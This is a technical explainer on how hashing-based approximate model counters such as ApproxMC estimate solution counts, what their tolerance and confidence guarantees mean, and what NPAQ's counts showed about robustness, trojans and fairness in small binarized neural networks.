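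The structure of the formulas suggests a reason. The projection set already consists of the network's inputs, and the circuits define other variables in terms of pixels rather than pixels in terms of one another, so Arjun has few definitions to find. The copying test must then use two copies of the whole network for each pixel. Even a successful test would save little. For example, when exactly three pixels must differ from the original image, any 99 pixels determine the last one. Dropping that pixel shortens the average XOR constraint from 50 variables to 49.5.

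Yang and colleagues gained much more by keeping each "at least k" condition whole instead of encoding it as a sorting circuit. The only extra variables left are then the unit outputs, which the input bits determine. This also shrinks the certificates, which must record a value for every variable in each solution they list.

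## How does random hashing estimate the number of solutions?

ApproxMC, the counter inside NPAQ, counts a small random share of the solutions and scales up the count. If the share is one in 2^55 and contains 40 solutions, the estimate is 40 × 2^55. There are far too many solutions to list, so ApproxMC selects a share of known size by adding random XOR constraints, each of which keeps about half of the solutions.

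### Halving a set without listing it

The simplest way to split a set of inputs is to fix one input bit, but the two parts can be very unequal. For example, 5,051 images are within two flips of an original 100-pixel image, and only 100 of them flip a particular pixel. Requiring that pixel to keep its original value therefore leaves 4,951 images. A parity condition on many pixels splits the set much more evenly. If we choose 50 pixels and require an even number of them to be flipped, 2,501 images satisfy the condition and 2,550 do not.

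To build each constraint, ApproxMC includes each variable of the projection set with probability one half, then chooses with equal probability whether an odd or an even number of the included variables must be true.

Any particular assignment satisfies a random parity constraint with probability one half, because the constraint is equally likely to require an odd or an even sum, whichever variables it includes. Two distinct assignments, x and y, differ on at least one variable, d. Once the other variables in the constraint are chosen, including or omitting d determines whether x and y have the same parity, so they do with probability one half. Whether x satisfies the constraint is therefore independent of whether y does, and both satisfy it with probability one quarter.

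Together, m constraints define a hash function h that maps each assignment to a string of m bits, one parity bit per constraint. A cell is the set of solutions that h maps to one randomly chosen string. A family of such functions is 2-universal (or pairwise independent) if, for any distinct assignments x and y and any m-bit strings a and b, a random member of the family has both h(x) = a and h(y) = b with probability 1/2^(2m). Independently drawn XOR constraints have this property because each one multiplies the probability by one quarter.

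The property also holds for any three distinct assignments, though the proof below needs it only for pairs. It fails for four because if three of the assignments 00, 01, 10 and 11 satisfy an XOR constraint, the fourth must too.

The toy network from the first section, which outputs 1 for 011, 101 and 111, shows what a single constraint does. There are 16 possible constraints on three variables, one for each combination of the eight subsets and two parities.

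| Solutions that satisfy the constraint | Number of constraints | Estimate (twice the number kept) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |

The average estimate is 3, which is correct, but a quarter of the constraints give 0 or 6. To get a reliable answer, ApproxMC also keeps enough solutions in the cell for the relative error to be small, repeats the whole procedure, and takes the median of the estimates.

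### The algorithm

The 2016 version of the counting algorithm, which Meel calls ApproxMC2, takes as input a CNF formula, a projection set S, a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ.

1. Compute a threshold, 1 + 9.84 (1 + ε/(1+ε)) (1 + 1/ε)².
2. Ask a SAT solver for solutions that differ on S, one at a time. If the solver runs out before reaching the threshold, return the number found, which is exact.
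3. Otherwise, draw |S| − 1 random XOR constraints over S, where |S| is the number of variables in S.
4. Find the smallest m for which the formula, together with the first m constraints, has fewer solutions than the threshold.
5. Count those solutions with the SAT solver, multiply by 2^m and record the result.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new constraints, t times in all, and return the median of the recorded results.

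With ε = 0.8, the threshold is 72.96, so a cell is small if it has at most 72 solutions. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses 73 in an example with the same tolerance. Its printed formula omits the leading 1, which makes no practical difference.

Step 2 matters for robustness because there can be few violating inputs. If 30 of the 5,051 images receive a wrong digit, ApproxMC returns the exact count without drawing any constraints.

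The threshold depends only on the tolerance ε, not on the size of the formula or the true count. It grows roughly with 1/ε², so a tolerance of 0.1 needs cells of up to about 1,300 solutions. In rare cases, all |S| − 1 constraints still leave too many solutions, so the round fails and ApproxMC2 records no estimate for it.

### Finding the right number of constraints

Baluta and colleagues report one fairness count whose natural logarithm is 41.82, so the count is about 2^60.33, or 1.5 billion billion. With 54 constraints the average cell has 81 solutions, just over the threshold, and with 55 it has 40. A typical round therefore stops at 55 constraints, though some stop at 54 because their cell is a little smaller than average.

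ApproxMC has to find this number without knowing the count. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) describes the original program, which tried each number of constraints in turn. It drew a completely new set of constraints at every step, so a small cell at 40 constraints did not guarantee a small one at 41. Any search that skipped ahead would have been unsafe.

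ApproxMC2 draws one list of constraints per round and uses the first m of them to define a cell. Adding a constraint can only remove solutions, so the cell for 41 constraints is part of the cell for 40. Cell sizes therefore never rise as m increases, and they drop below the threshold at exactly one point, which the program can find by increasing m in jumps and then using binary search.

Suppose the fairness formula has 66 variables in its projection set. The first round of Meel's search would typically try these values of m:

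1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 48, 56, 52, 54, 55.

The algorithm tries a few small values of m, doubles m until the cell is small, then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest m known to give a big cell and the smallest known to give a small one. This takes 13 checks instead of 55. The next round starts from the previous answer, 55, finds a small cell there and a big one at 54, and stops after two checks. Starting from the previous answer affects only the running time, because the constraints drawn in a round already determine which m is right.

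Showing that a cell is too big takes 73 solver calls, one for each solution found. Counting a cell of 40 solutions takes 41 calls, because the last call has to prove that no other solution exists. With nine rounds, which is enough for δ = 0.2, the fairness count would need roughly 1,800 calls. This is in line with Meel's experiments at ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, where the listed benchmarks took between 1,219 and 2,308 calls.

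The number of solver calls grows with log |S| × log(1/δ) / ε², whereas the 2013 algorithm had |S| in place of log |S|. Meel compared the two programs on the same formulas. On a program-synthesis benchmark, the calls fell from 34,815 to 2,308 and the time from 20,557 seconds to 1,778. On the karatsuba benchmark, the calls fell from 13,360 to 1,378, but the time fell by only 18 per cent, from 28,818 seconds to 23,554. Some solver calls are much harder than others, and a better search cannot avoid the hard ones near the final value of m. The later section on network size discusses what makes them hard.

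Nested cells also let the program reuse its work. A solution that satisfies the first 56 constraints must satisfy the first 55. Tan and colleagues explain that the current implementation stores past solutions and reuses them when the search goes back to fewer constraints.

### Why a single round is usually close

Let N be the true number of solutions. With m constraints, each solution lands in the cell with probability 1/2^m, so the average cell size is μ = N/2^m.

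We can see how far the cell size strays from this average by writing it as a sum of N variables, one per solution, each equal to 1 if the solution is in the cell and 0 if not. Each variable has a variance of (1/2^m)(1 − 1/2^m), which is less than 1/2^m. The XOR constraints make the variables pairwise independent, so the variance of the cell size is the sum of these variances, which is at most μ. A cell that averages 40 solutions therefore has a standard deviation of at most about 6.3.

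Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a probability. It states that a random quantity differs from its average by d or more with probability at most its variance divided by d². An estimate is too low when the cell has fewer than μ/(1+ε) solutions, which is a shortfall of more than μ × ε/(1+ε). Putting this distance into the inequality gives

probability of a deviation this large ≤ (1 + 1/ε)² / μ.

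With ε = 0.8, the bound is about 5.06/μ. It is 0.13 for an average of 40 solutions, but above 1, and therefore uninformative, for an average of 5. This is why ApproxMC stops adding constraints while dozens of solutions remain and counts those, rather than continuing until only one is left.

The constants in the threshold follow from the same inequality. Let m* be the largest number of constraints for which μ is at least 4.92 (1 + 1/ε)², which is 24.9 at ε = 0.8. One more constraint would take μ below 24.9, so μ lies between 24.9 and 49.8 at m*, and the chance of a large deviation is at most 1/4.92. With an acceptable excess over the average, a cell at m* may have up to 49.8 × 1.444 = 72 solutions, which is the threshold before adding the 1. A cell of acceptable size at m* therefore always counts as small, and the search goes no further than m*.

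The search might stop before m*, so the proof has to cover those cases too. Meel bounds the probabilities of four events and adds the bounds. For cells that are too small, he uses a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which gives slightly better bounds. The last column shows his steps applied to the fairness count, for which m* is 55.

| What goes wrong | Bound for any count | Bound for N = 2^60.33 at ε = 0.8 |
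|---|---|---|
| The cell is already small at m* − 3 | 1/62.5 | 0.005 |
| The cell at m* − 2 is too small for a good estimate | 1/20.68 | 0.030 |
| The cell at m* − 1 is too small for a good estimate | 1/10.84 | 0.059 |
| The cell at m* is too far from its average in either direction | 1/4.92 | 0.126 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The table has no row for an overestimate at m* − 1 or m* − 2 because cells there average at least 49.8 solutions, so a cell that counts as small cannot be too far above the average. It also has no row for a search that goes past m*, because that can happen only if the cell at m* has at least 73 solutions, which the fourth row already covers.

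A single round is therefore wrong with probability at most 0.36, whatever the formula. The first row requires ε to be at most 1, a condition that Tan and colleagues found missing from the original pen-and-paper proof when they wrote a machine-checked one, which a later section describes. The fairness count shows that 0.36 is a worst case, which applies when the average cell at m* is as small as possible. The bound is lower for most counts.

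### The median, and how many rounds it takes

One round in three could still be wrong, possibly by a lot. Taking the median of several rounds protects against a single huge overestimate, which could distort an average. For the median of nine estimates to be outside the tolerance, at least five of them must be outside it. If each is wrong independently with probability 0.36, the chance of five or more wrong estimates is 0.189, which is below the δ of 0.2. Seven rounds would not be enough, because the chance of four or more wrong estimates is 0.217.

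The published formula sets the number of rounds t to 17 log₂(3/δ), rounded up. For δ = 0.2 this gives 67, far more than nine. The formula simplifies the proof, but the same proof works with any t for which the binomial calculation gives at most δ. The implementations use the smallest odd t that meets this condition.

Each round takes about as long as the last, so running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Yang and Meel (2023), in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*, point out that this is why researchers usually report ApproxMC's results with a fairly large δ, such as 0.1. They also found that the older proof is looser than necessary because it counts rounds that are too high together with rounds that are too low. The median is too high only if at least half of the rounds are too high, and too low only if at least half are too low.

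In the fairness count, for example, an estimate can be too high only if the cell with 55 constraints has 73 or more solutions, because 72 × 2^55 is still within the tolerance. The average for that cell is 40, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of this is below 4 per cent. The chance that five rounds out of nine are too high is then about one in 100,000, so nearly all of the risk comes from underestimates.

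Yang and Meel add a rounding step to each round of their counter, RoundMC, which lets them prove a much smaller bound on the probability of the more likely of the two errors. The counter therefore needs fewer rounds, and each round takes as long as before.

| δ | Printed formula | ApproxMC in practice | RoundMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67 | 9 | – |
| 0.1 | 84 | 21 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 197 | 117 | 19 |

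On 1,890 benchmark formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, RoundMC counted the solutions of 204 more formulas than ApproxMC4 and was about four times as fast. The gain is largest when an analyst wants high confidence, which Yang and Meel say includes quantitative verification. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the work by about 5.6 with ApproxMC and 3.8 with RoundMC.

### Where the method came from

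In the early 1980s, Michael Sipser used universal hashing to estimate the size of a set, and Larry Stockmeyer built an approximate counting method on this technique. Stockmeyer's method assumed access to an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers hard logical questions, so nobody could run it in practice. Li, Jiang and Xue (2026), in *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization*, instead trace the idea to Leslie Valiant's work on formulas with a single solution.

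A simpler form of the test checks only whether any solution survives l random constraints. If the formula has at least 2^(l+2) solutions, one probably survives, and if it has fewer than 2^(l−2), probably none does. Between those limits the result is uninformative, so the test leaves a sixteenfold range of uncertainty. In theory, joining T separate copies of the formula narrows this range, because it raises the count to the power T and so reduces the uncertainty factor to its T-th root. Five copies would reduce a factor of 16 to 1.74, but would increase the number of variables in NPAQ's largest formulas from 3.5 million to 17.5 million. ApproxMC instead gains precision by counting more solutions in the cell, which keeps the formula the same size.

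In 2006, Carla Gomes, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman put random XOR constraints to practical use in MBound, which ran a SAT solver on the constrained formulas and returned lower or upper bounds on the count. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, MBound's performance and the quality of its bounds depended on settings that were hard to choose, and it could not guarantee that a bound was close to the true count. Their 2013 program was the first practical counter for CNF formulas to guarantee both a tolerance and a confidence. Its cells held at most 52 solutions at ε = 0.8, fewer than ApproxMC2's, but its guarantee for each round was weaker. Its formula for the number of rounds was 35 log₂(3/δ), which gives 137 at δ = 0.2, though the program itself took a smaller number from a precomputed table.

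ApproxMC3 and ApproxMC4 use the 2016 algorithm but change the SAT solver, CryptoMiniSat. The solver directly accepts CNF-XOR formulas, which combine ordinary clauses with XOR constraints. NPAQ used ApproxMC3, the first version with a solver redesigned for such formulas. The version that Tan and colleagues certified in 2024 also uses the 2016 algorithm, without Yang and Meel's rounding step.

Hashing-based counting also applies to formulas that combine propositional logic with other theories, such as arithmetic. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) presents a counter for these formulas called pact. With XOR constraints, pact uses the same formula for the number of rounds, 17 log(3/δ). It can also use constraints based on arithmetic modulo a prime p, each of which divides the solutions into p parts instead of two.

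### Unlucky constraints

The proof bounds the variance averaged over all possible choices of constraints, but each round uses only one choice, whose variance can be much higher. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (Thornton, 2026) finds that on the outputs of real circuits, the variance for individual choices is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few choices have variance far above the average.

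The toy network shows one way this can happen. All three of its solutions have x3 = 1, so a constraint on x3 alone keeps either all of them or none, as does the empty constraint, which includes no variables. These two subsets, each with two possible parities, give the four bad constraints in the earlier table. If we leave out x3 and rule out the empty constraint, every remaining constraint keeps one or two solutions. The average is still 1.5, but the variance falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

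Thornton generalises this by sampling a few solutions, finding the parities that all of them share, and drawing constraints that avoid them. He proves that the resulting variance never exceeds that of ordinary pairwise independent constraints, so a counter that uses his constraints keeps its guarantee. In his tests, a counter with a single draw of constraints missed the true count less often, even when the sampled solutions were close together.

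The tests used circuit outputs and ApproxMC's benchmark formulas, so the benefit for BNNs is uncertain. The most obvious parities shared by all solutions of a BNN specification come from a trojan's fixed trigger pixels, which the projection set can leave out. A robustness formula that requires exactly three flipped pixels also fixes the parity over all 100 pixels. But a random constraint includes all 100 pixels with probability 1/2^100, and the few constraints needed for such a small set of solutions are very unlikely to combine into one that does. Thornton's method would probably help more with a network whose violating inputs share many parities that the analyst cannot identify in advance.

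## What does a count with tolerance and confidence guarantee?

Before counting, an analyst gives ApproxMC a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ. If N is the true number of solutions and c is the estimate, the guarantee is

Pr[ N/(1+ε) ≤ c ≤ (1+ε)N ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Baluta and colleagues call this a "PAC-style" guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". The tolerance ε sets how far the estimate may be from the true count, and δ limits the probability that it falls outside that range. With NPAQ's defaults of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is between 56 and 180 per cent of the true count with probability at least 0.8.

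An analyst knows c and wants N, so it is more useful to rearrange the inequality as c/(1+ε) ≤ N ≤ (1+ε)c. At the default settings, an estimate of 9,000 violating images means that the true number is between 5,000 and 16,200, unless that run's estimate fell outside the tolerance.

### What the probability refers to

The network, the property and the true count N are fixed. Only the estimate c is random, because ApproxMC draws its XOR constraints at random. If many analysts counted the same formula, each with fresh constraints, at most a fifth of them on average would get an estimate outside the tolerance. This holds for every formula, regardless of how the network was trained.

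The count estimates the share of inputs on which the network behaves well, and δ = 0.2 means that this estimate has at most a 20 per cent chance of falling outside the tolerance. The guarantee covers only the network encoded in the formula, because retraining produces a different network and therefore a different formula to count. δ also doesn't give the probability of failure in deployment, where inputs arrive in proportions that the formula doesn't describe.

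The guarantee applies to a run that the analyst commits to in advance. Someone who counts a formula ten times and publishes the lowest estimate has a much greater chance of being wrong than δ. Repeating a run with the same random bits gives the same estimate, so agreement between two such runs is no evidence that the estimate is accurate. The random bits must also be fair. Tan and colleagues certified ApproxMC assuming a trusted source of random bits, and found that the program had been sampling them with a slight bias, which the developers have since fixed.

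### When the count is exact

When a formula has fewer solutions than the threshold, ApproxMC lists them all, so the reported count is exact and δ does not apply. A count of zero is the most useful because it proves that no input in the region violates the requirement. Of the 960 robustness formulas that Yang and colleagues tested, 125 had no solutions.

These answers depend on a sound SAT solver. Anyone can check a reported solution by running the network on it, but a solver that wrongly stops early makes the count too low, possibly zero, and a smaller δ does not prevent this. Both certification projects, in 2024 and 2025, found bugs in ApproxMC's solver, CryptoMiniSat. One was in its handling of XOR constraints and the other in its new built-in support for BNN units.

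A tighter tolerance raises the threshold, so ApproxMC can sometimes give an exact count instead of an estimate. Suppose 561 of the 5,051 images within two flips of an original are violations. ApproxMC can only estimate this number at ε = 0.8, but at ε = 0.1 it lists all 561 and stops. Listing them would probably take fewer solver calls than the nine rounds at ε = 0.8.

| ε | Exact up to | Range for the true count, given c | Highest estimate that certifies a limit of 10% | Ratio needed to rank two estimates |
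|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72 | 0.56c to 1.8c | 5.6% | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 119 | 0.67c to 1.5c | 6.7% | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 228 | 0.77c to 1.3c | 7.7% | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 1,299 | 0.91c to 1.1c | 9.1% | 1.21 |

### Certifying a limit

Suppose a buyer requires that fewer than 10 per cent of the images in a region be violations. At ε = 0.8, an estimate of 8 per cent does not show that the region meets this requirement, because the true share could be as high as 14.4 per cent. The estimate multiplied by 1 + ε has to be below 10 per cent, so the estimate itself must be below about 5.6 per cent.

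Some networks that meet the requirement will fail this test. If the true share is 6 per cent, a valid estimate could be anywhere from 3.3 to 10.8 per cent, and most of that range is too high to certify the network. ApproxMC is guaranteed to give a low enough estimate with probability 1 − δ only if the true share is below 10/3.24, or about 3.1 per cent. If the estimate is between 5.6 and 18 per cent, the analyst cannot tell whether the network meets the requirement and should count again with a smaller ε.

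Only an underestimate can produce a false certificate, but underestimates account for most of the risk of error. Few buyers would accept a certificate with up to a one-in-five chance of being wrong, so certification also calls for a smaller δ.

### Comparing two networks

Suppose the estimates for networks A and B are a and b, with a the larger. If both are within tolerance, the true count for A is at least a/(1+ε) and the true count for B is at most (1+ε)b. A is then guaranteed to have more violations only if a/b is greater than (1+ε)², which is 3.24 at ε = 0.8. Both estimates are within tolerance with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 0.6 at the default settings. If one of the counts is exact, a/b only has to exceed 1 + ε.

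When the ratio is smaller, the two estimates don't show which network is better. They don't show that the networks are about equal either, since two estimates of 1,000 are compatible with true counts of 556 and 1,800.

When two networks make many of the same mistakes, counting only the mistakes they don't share gives a sharper comparison. Suppose A gets 1,000 images wrong and B gets 800 wrong, with 750 images in common. Separate estimates at ε = 0.8 can't prove that A is worse. A specification that contains both networks lets the analyst count the 250 images that only A gets wrong and the 50 that only B gets wrong. The second count is below the threshold and therefore exact, and any valid estimate of the first is at least 139. Dividing 139 by 1.8 shows that only A gets at least 77 images wrong, which is more than 50, so A is worse. The formula must encode both networks, like the two-copy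 formulas NPAQ uses for fairness.

### Many counts at once

NPAQ's main robustness test used 480 formulas, one for each combination of four networks, 30 images and four distances. The default δ = 0.2 applies to each formula separately, so the expected number of estimates outside the tolerance could be as high as 96.

An analyst can use the union bound to make a claim about all 480 estimates at once. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With δ = 0.2 for each formula, the sum is 480 × 0.2 = 96, which is useless as a bound because a probability cannot exceed 1. For 80 per cent confidence that every estimate is within tolerance, each formula needs δ = 0.2/480, or about 0.0004. By the binomial calculation from the previous section, this takes 137 rounds per formula instead of nine, about 15 times as many. With the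 rounding step that Yang and Meel added in RoundMC, 21 rounds are enough.

The union bound holds even if the errors are related. Assuming independent constraints for each formula would relax the required δ only from 0.00042 to 0.00046. Exact counts help because their δ is zero, so they drop out of the sum.

If 30 estimates are each within a factor of 1.8 of their true counts, their average is within a factor of 1.8 of the average of the true counts. Setting δ = 0.2/30 for each image gives 80 per cent confidence in this. With δ = 0.2 for each image, the average has no such guarantee. A few estimates outside the tolerance might barely change the average, but they could also change it a lot, because the guarantee doesn't limit their error.

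### Relative and additive error

The tolerance is relative, so it scales with the count. The usual alternative is an additive error, such as "within one percentage point", which testing a network on random inputs normally gives. Which is better depends on how common violations are.

| True share of violations | Relative, ε = 0.8 | Additive, one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% to 18% | 9% to 11% |
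| 2^−40 (about one in a trillion) | 2^−40.8 to 2^−39.2 | 0 to 1% |

For a share of 10 per cent, an additive estimate is far more informative than a relative one. For a share of 2^−40, an additive estimate can't distinguish the network from one with no violations. The difference can matter because NPAQ's trojan formulas cover 2^96 possible images, and 2^−40 of these is 2^56, or 72 million billion images. A relative estimate would put the number between 40 and 130 million billion. Baluta and colleagues say they avoided random sampling because rare events would need an intractable number of samples.

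Because the error is relative, it is also important to count the rarer outcome. Suppose a network treats 90 per cent of pairs of people equally. If an analyst counts the equal pairs and gets an estimate of 90 per cent, the true share could be as low as 50 per cent at ε = 0.8, so up to half of all pairs might be treated unequally. If the analyst counts the unequal pairs instead and gets 10 per cent, their true share could be at most 18 per cent.

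### What tighter settings cost

Baluta and colleagues tested the effect of ε and δ on three fairness formulas, all from one income-prediction network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 units. The count for each formula is the number of pairs of records in which changing one sensitive feature raises the prediction from low to high. The table gives the natural logarithm of each estimate and the running time in hours.

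| ε | δ | Marital status | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 39.13 (0.34 h) | 40.73 (0.27 h) | 41.91 (0.27 h) |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 39.09 (0.80 h) | 40.65 (0.42 h) | 41.88 (0.40 h) |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 39.08 (1.35 h) | 40.64 (0.68 h) | 41.81 (0.62 h) |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 39.10 (8.79 h) | 40.68 (3.10 h) | 41.82 (3.23 h) |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 39.07 (15.74 h) | 40.67 (5.80 h) | 41.81 (6.02 h) |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 39.07 (22.48 h) | 40.67 (8.21 h) | 41.81 (8.22 h) |
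| 0.1 | 0.01 | over 24 h | 40.68 (14.68 h) | 41.81 (15.48 h) |

The natural logarithms of the estimates for any one formula differ by at most 0.10, a ratio of about 1.1 between the estimates. The guarantee allows much larger errors, since with ε = 0.8 the logarithm can be off by 0.59 in either direction. Baluta and colleagues conclude that a smaller ε does not make the estimates much more precise for these formulas.

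Counting took about 16 times as long on average at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 0.8, with ratios of 26 for marital status and about 12 for the other two. Baluta and colleagues write that the number of solver calls depends only on δ, but this conflicts with Meel's analysis, in which the calls also grow with 1/ε². The solver has to find the solutions in a cell one by one, and a cell can hold 18 times as many at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 0.8, which is roughly in line with the slowdown.

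Counting for race and gender took nearly five times as long when δ was lowered from 0.2 to 0.01. At that rate, the marital status formula would have needed about 42 hours, which is over the 24-hour limit. By the binomial calculation, the number of rounds rises from nine to 67, a factor of more than seven. The time probably grew less than that because the initial listing and the first search for the right number of constraints happen only once per formula.

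For three formulas, the estimates at ε = 0.8 were about 3, 5 and 9 per cent higher than those at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. Nobody knows the exact counts, but the guarantee at ε = 0.1 is narrow enough for those estimates to serve as a reference. Three formulas from one small network are limited evidence.

### Why the errors are usually smaller than the bound

We would expect errors of this size if cell sizes varied like ordinary random samples. The size of a cell that averages 40 solutions has a standard deviation of at most 6.3, or 16 per cent of the average. If cell sizes follow a bell curve, the median of nine rounds has a standard deviation of between 6 and 7 per cent, so the typical error is about 5 per cent.

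The proof can't assume a normal distribution, so it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds even for the worst distribution with a given average and variance. It then adds up the failure probabilities as if the failures never overlapped. Both steps are valid, but together they leave a large safety margin.

Comparisons with exact counters show the same margin. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the first version of ApproxMC with an exact counter on 95 formulas. Every estimate was within the tolerance of 0.75, and the overall relative error was 0.033. *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014) reports an observed error of 0.16 even when the requested confidence was only 0.6, and describes the theoretical analysis as conservative. Meel later found an average error of 0.021 for ApproxMC2 against a tolerance of 0.8, and 0.036 for the original program on the same formulas. He used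 the geometric mean, which a few large errors affect less than an ordinary average. (His printed formula for the error gives negative values for underestimates, so it presumably contains a misprint.)

Comparisons with exact counts are good evidence about typical behaviour, but they can't replace the bound, because they only cover formulas that an exact counter could finish. Harder formulas may behave differently. Large errors also occur in practice. Yang and Meel measured an error of about 0.1 for RoundMC at a tolerance of 0.8, but four of its counts were slightly above the upper limit.

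It should be possible to measure ApproxMC's error on BNNs directly by comparing its counts with exact ones. In the 2025 experiments, the exact counter Ganak finished 424 of the 960 robustness formulas, and ApproxMC finished 770. Yang and colleagues compared the counters' speed and the number of formulas each finished, but did not report how their counts compared. Until someone publishes that comparison, an analyst can reasonably expect an error of 5 or 10 per cent at ε = 0.8, but should use the factor of 1.8 for any claim that has to hold.

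### What the number leaves out

Even an exact count covers only the inputs that the specification describes. If the count is zero within two flips of one image, it could still be nonzero within three flips or around other images. The guarantee doesn't cover those cases for any ε and δ.

The count also weights every violation equally. If one network reads a 1 as a 7 and another reads a 1 as a 9 on the same number of images, they have the same count, although the first error costs less on a cheque. An analyst who cares about the difference can count each kind of error separately by specifying the wrong label in the property.

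Finally, an attacker may find a violation easily even when the count is small. If violations make up 2^−40 of the region, someone trying random inputs would need about a trillion attempts, but an attacker who has the network's weights can run a SAT solver instead. Yang and colleagues' solver settled each of the 960 robustness formulas within 75 seconds, which for the 835 with solutions meant finding a violating image, whether the region contained a few of them or millions.

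## What have the counts shown about robustness, trojans and fairness?

Baluta and colleagues, who developed NPAQ, set up 1,056 counts to study robustness, trojans and fairness in small networks that they had trained themselves. Much of the later counting work on BNNs reuses their network shapes or formulas.

### The networks and the data

All the networks have one of four shapes.

| Name | Units in each hidden layer | Parameters (digit network) | Test accuracy on digits |
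|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1 | 100 | 11,110 | 76% |
| ARCH2 | 50, 20 | 6,280 | 79% |
| ARCH3 | 100, 50 | 15,660 | 80% |
| ARCH4 | 200, 100, 100 | 51,410 | 88% |

The paper reports only the smallest and largest parameter counts. The other two are sums of the weights and one bias per unit, and the same calculation reproduces the reported figures.

The digit networks' accuracy is low partly because the MNIST images were shrunk to 10 × 10. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained a much larger BNN on the full 28 × 28 images and reached 96.5 per cent. The income networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using the UCI Adult dataset of 48,842 census records of 66 bits each. An income network of the ARCH2 shape has only about 4,400 parameters, so the range of 6,280 to 51,410 published for all the networks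 seems to cover only the digit networks.

The 84 networks consist of four plain digit networks, 16 retrained to resist adversarial examples, 60 with a trojan and four for income. They give 480 robustness formulas for the plain networks and 480 for the retrained ones, plus 60 trojan formulas and 36 fairness formulas. NPAQ finished all but 31 of the formulas within the 24-hour limit, and 27 of those came from ARCH4.

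### Robustness of the plain networks

Baluta and colleagues picked 30 test images at random and, for each network, counted the violating images at each of four distances. The table gives the average share of violations, excluding images whose counts timed out. Any number in brackets is how many of the 30 counts timed out.

| Network | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
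| ARCH1 | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| ARCH2 | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| ARCH3 | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% (4) |
| ARCH4 | 13.1% | 16.0% (1) | 21.2% (4) | 38.7% (17) |

For ARCH1, 561 of the 5,051 images within two flips are violations, or 11.1 per cent. As expected, violations become more common for every network as more flips are allowed.

The 38.7 per cent average for ARCH4 covers only 13 of the 30 images. The true average would be 17 per cent if the other 17 images had no violations, and 73 per cent if they had only violations. The missing images may well not be a random sample. Zhang and colleagues ran NPAQ on a network of their own with 784 inputs, using ten images and an eight-hour limit. At three flips and again at four, NPAQ failed on the only two images with any violations and found none around the other eight, which gives an average of zero. ARCH4's missing images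 could likewise make its average too low, or they could make it too high.

Recounting ARCH4 is also harder for outsiders, because the formulas that Baluta, Shen and colleagues released for testing other counters cover only ARCH1 to ARCH3, with at most three flips (*NPAQ Benchmarks*).

ARCH3 has fewer adversarial images than ARCH1 up to four flips, although Baluta and colleagues conclude that ARCH1 has the fewest of the four networks at every distance. ARCH2 has the most at these distances. ARCH4, the most accurate network, has the most only at five flips, where most of its counts are missing, although the paper reports this as a general result. None of these differences shows which network is worse, because at ε = 0.8 one estimate would have to be more than 3.24 times the other, and the largest ratio between two networks at the same distance is 1.74.

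The NPAQ paper does not make clear what counts as a violation, but the numbers suggest it is a change from the network's own answer for the original image, rather than from the correct digit. ARCH1 misreads 24 per cent of test images, so about seven of the 30 should have been wrong before any pixel changed. Most images within two flips of a misread image would probably be misread too, so measuring against the correct digit would push the average above 20 per cent. The measured average was 11.1 per cent, although a sample of only 30 could have contained few misread images.

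Zhang and colleagues do measure against the correct digit, and their shares of violations are much higher. They trained networks with the shapes of ARCH1, ARCH2 and ARCH3 on 10 × 10 images. Using their exact counter, BDD4BNN, they found that 35.8, 44.8 and 27.8 per cent of the images within two flips were violations. The definition is only one possible reason for the gap, because their networks came from different training runs and they used one image per digit. Still, the robustness figures in the two papers may measure different quantities.

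### Do hardened networks do worse?

Adversarial training is a standard defence against adversarial examples. Engineers generate altered images that fool the network, label them correctly and train on them. Baluta and colleagues tested two versions, both of which change at most two pixels. Both use the fast gradient sign method, which chooses the pixels to change using the gradient of the network's error.

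In the first version, they made altered copies of the training images in advance and retrained the network on the original and altered images together. In the second, they made the altered images during retraining and replaced half of each batch with them. They saved each network after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and after five, then counted violations within two flips of the same 30 images as before.

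| Network | Plain | Defence 1, epoch 1 | Defence 1, epoch 5 | Defence 2, epoch 1 | Defence 2, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1 | 561 | 942 | 776 | 615 | 960 |
| ARCH2 | 789 | 1,063 | 1,249 | 664 | 932 |
| ARCH3 | 518 | 639 | 431 | 961 | 804 |
| ARCH4 | 664 | 607 | 890 | 549 | 619 |

The plain network has fewer violations in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Baluta and colleagues say this confirms an earlier suggestion by Angus Galloway, Graham Taylor and Medhat Moussa that plain BNNs may be more robust than hardened ones. They also cite the experiment as the kind of analysis that could refute the claim that BNNs are intrinsically robust, but it can't do that because every network in it is a BNN.

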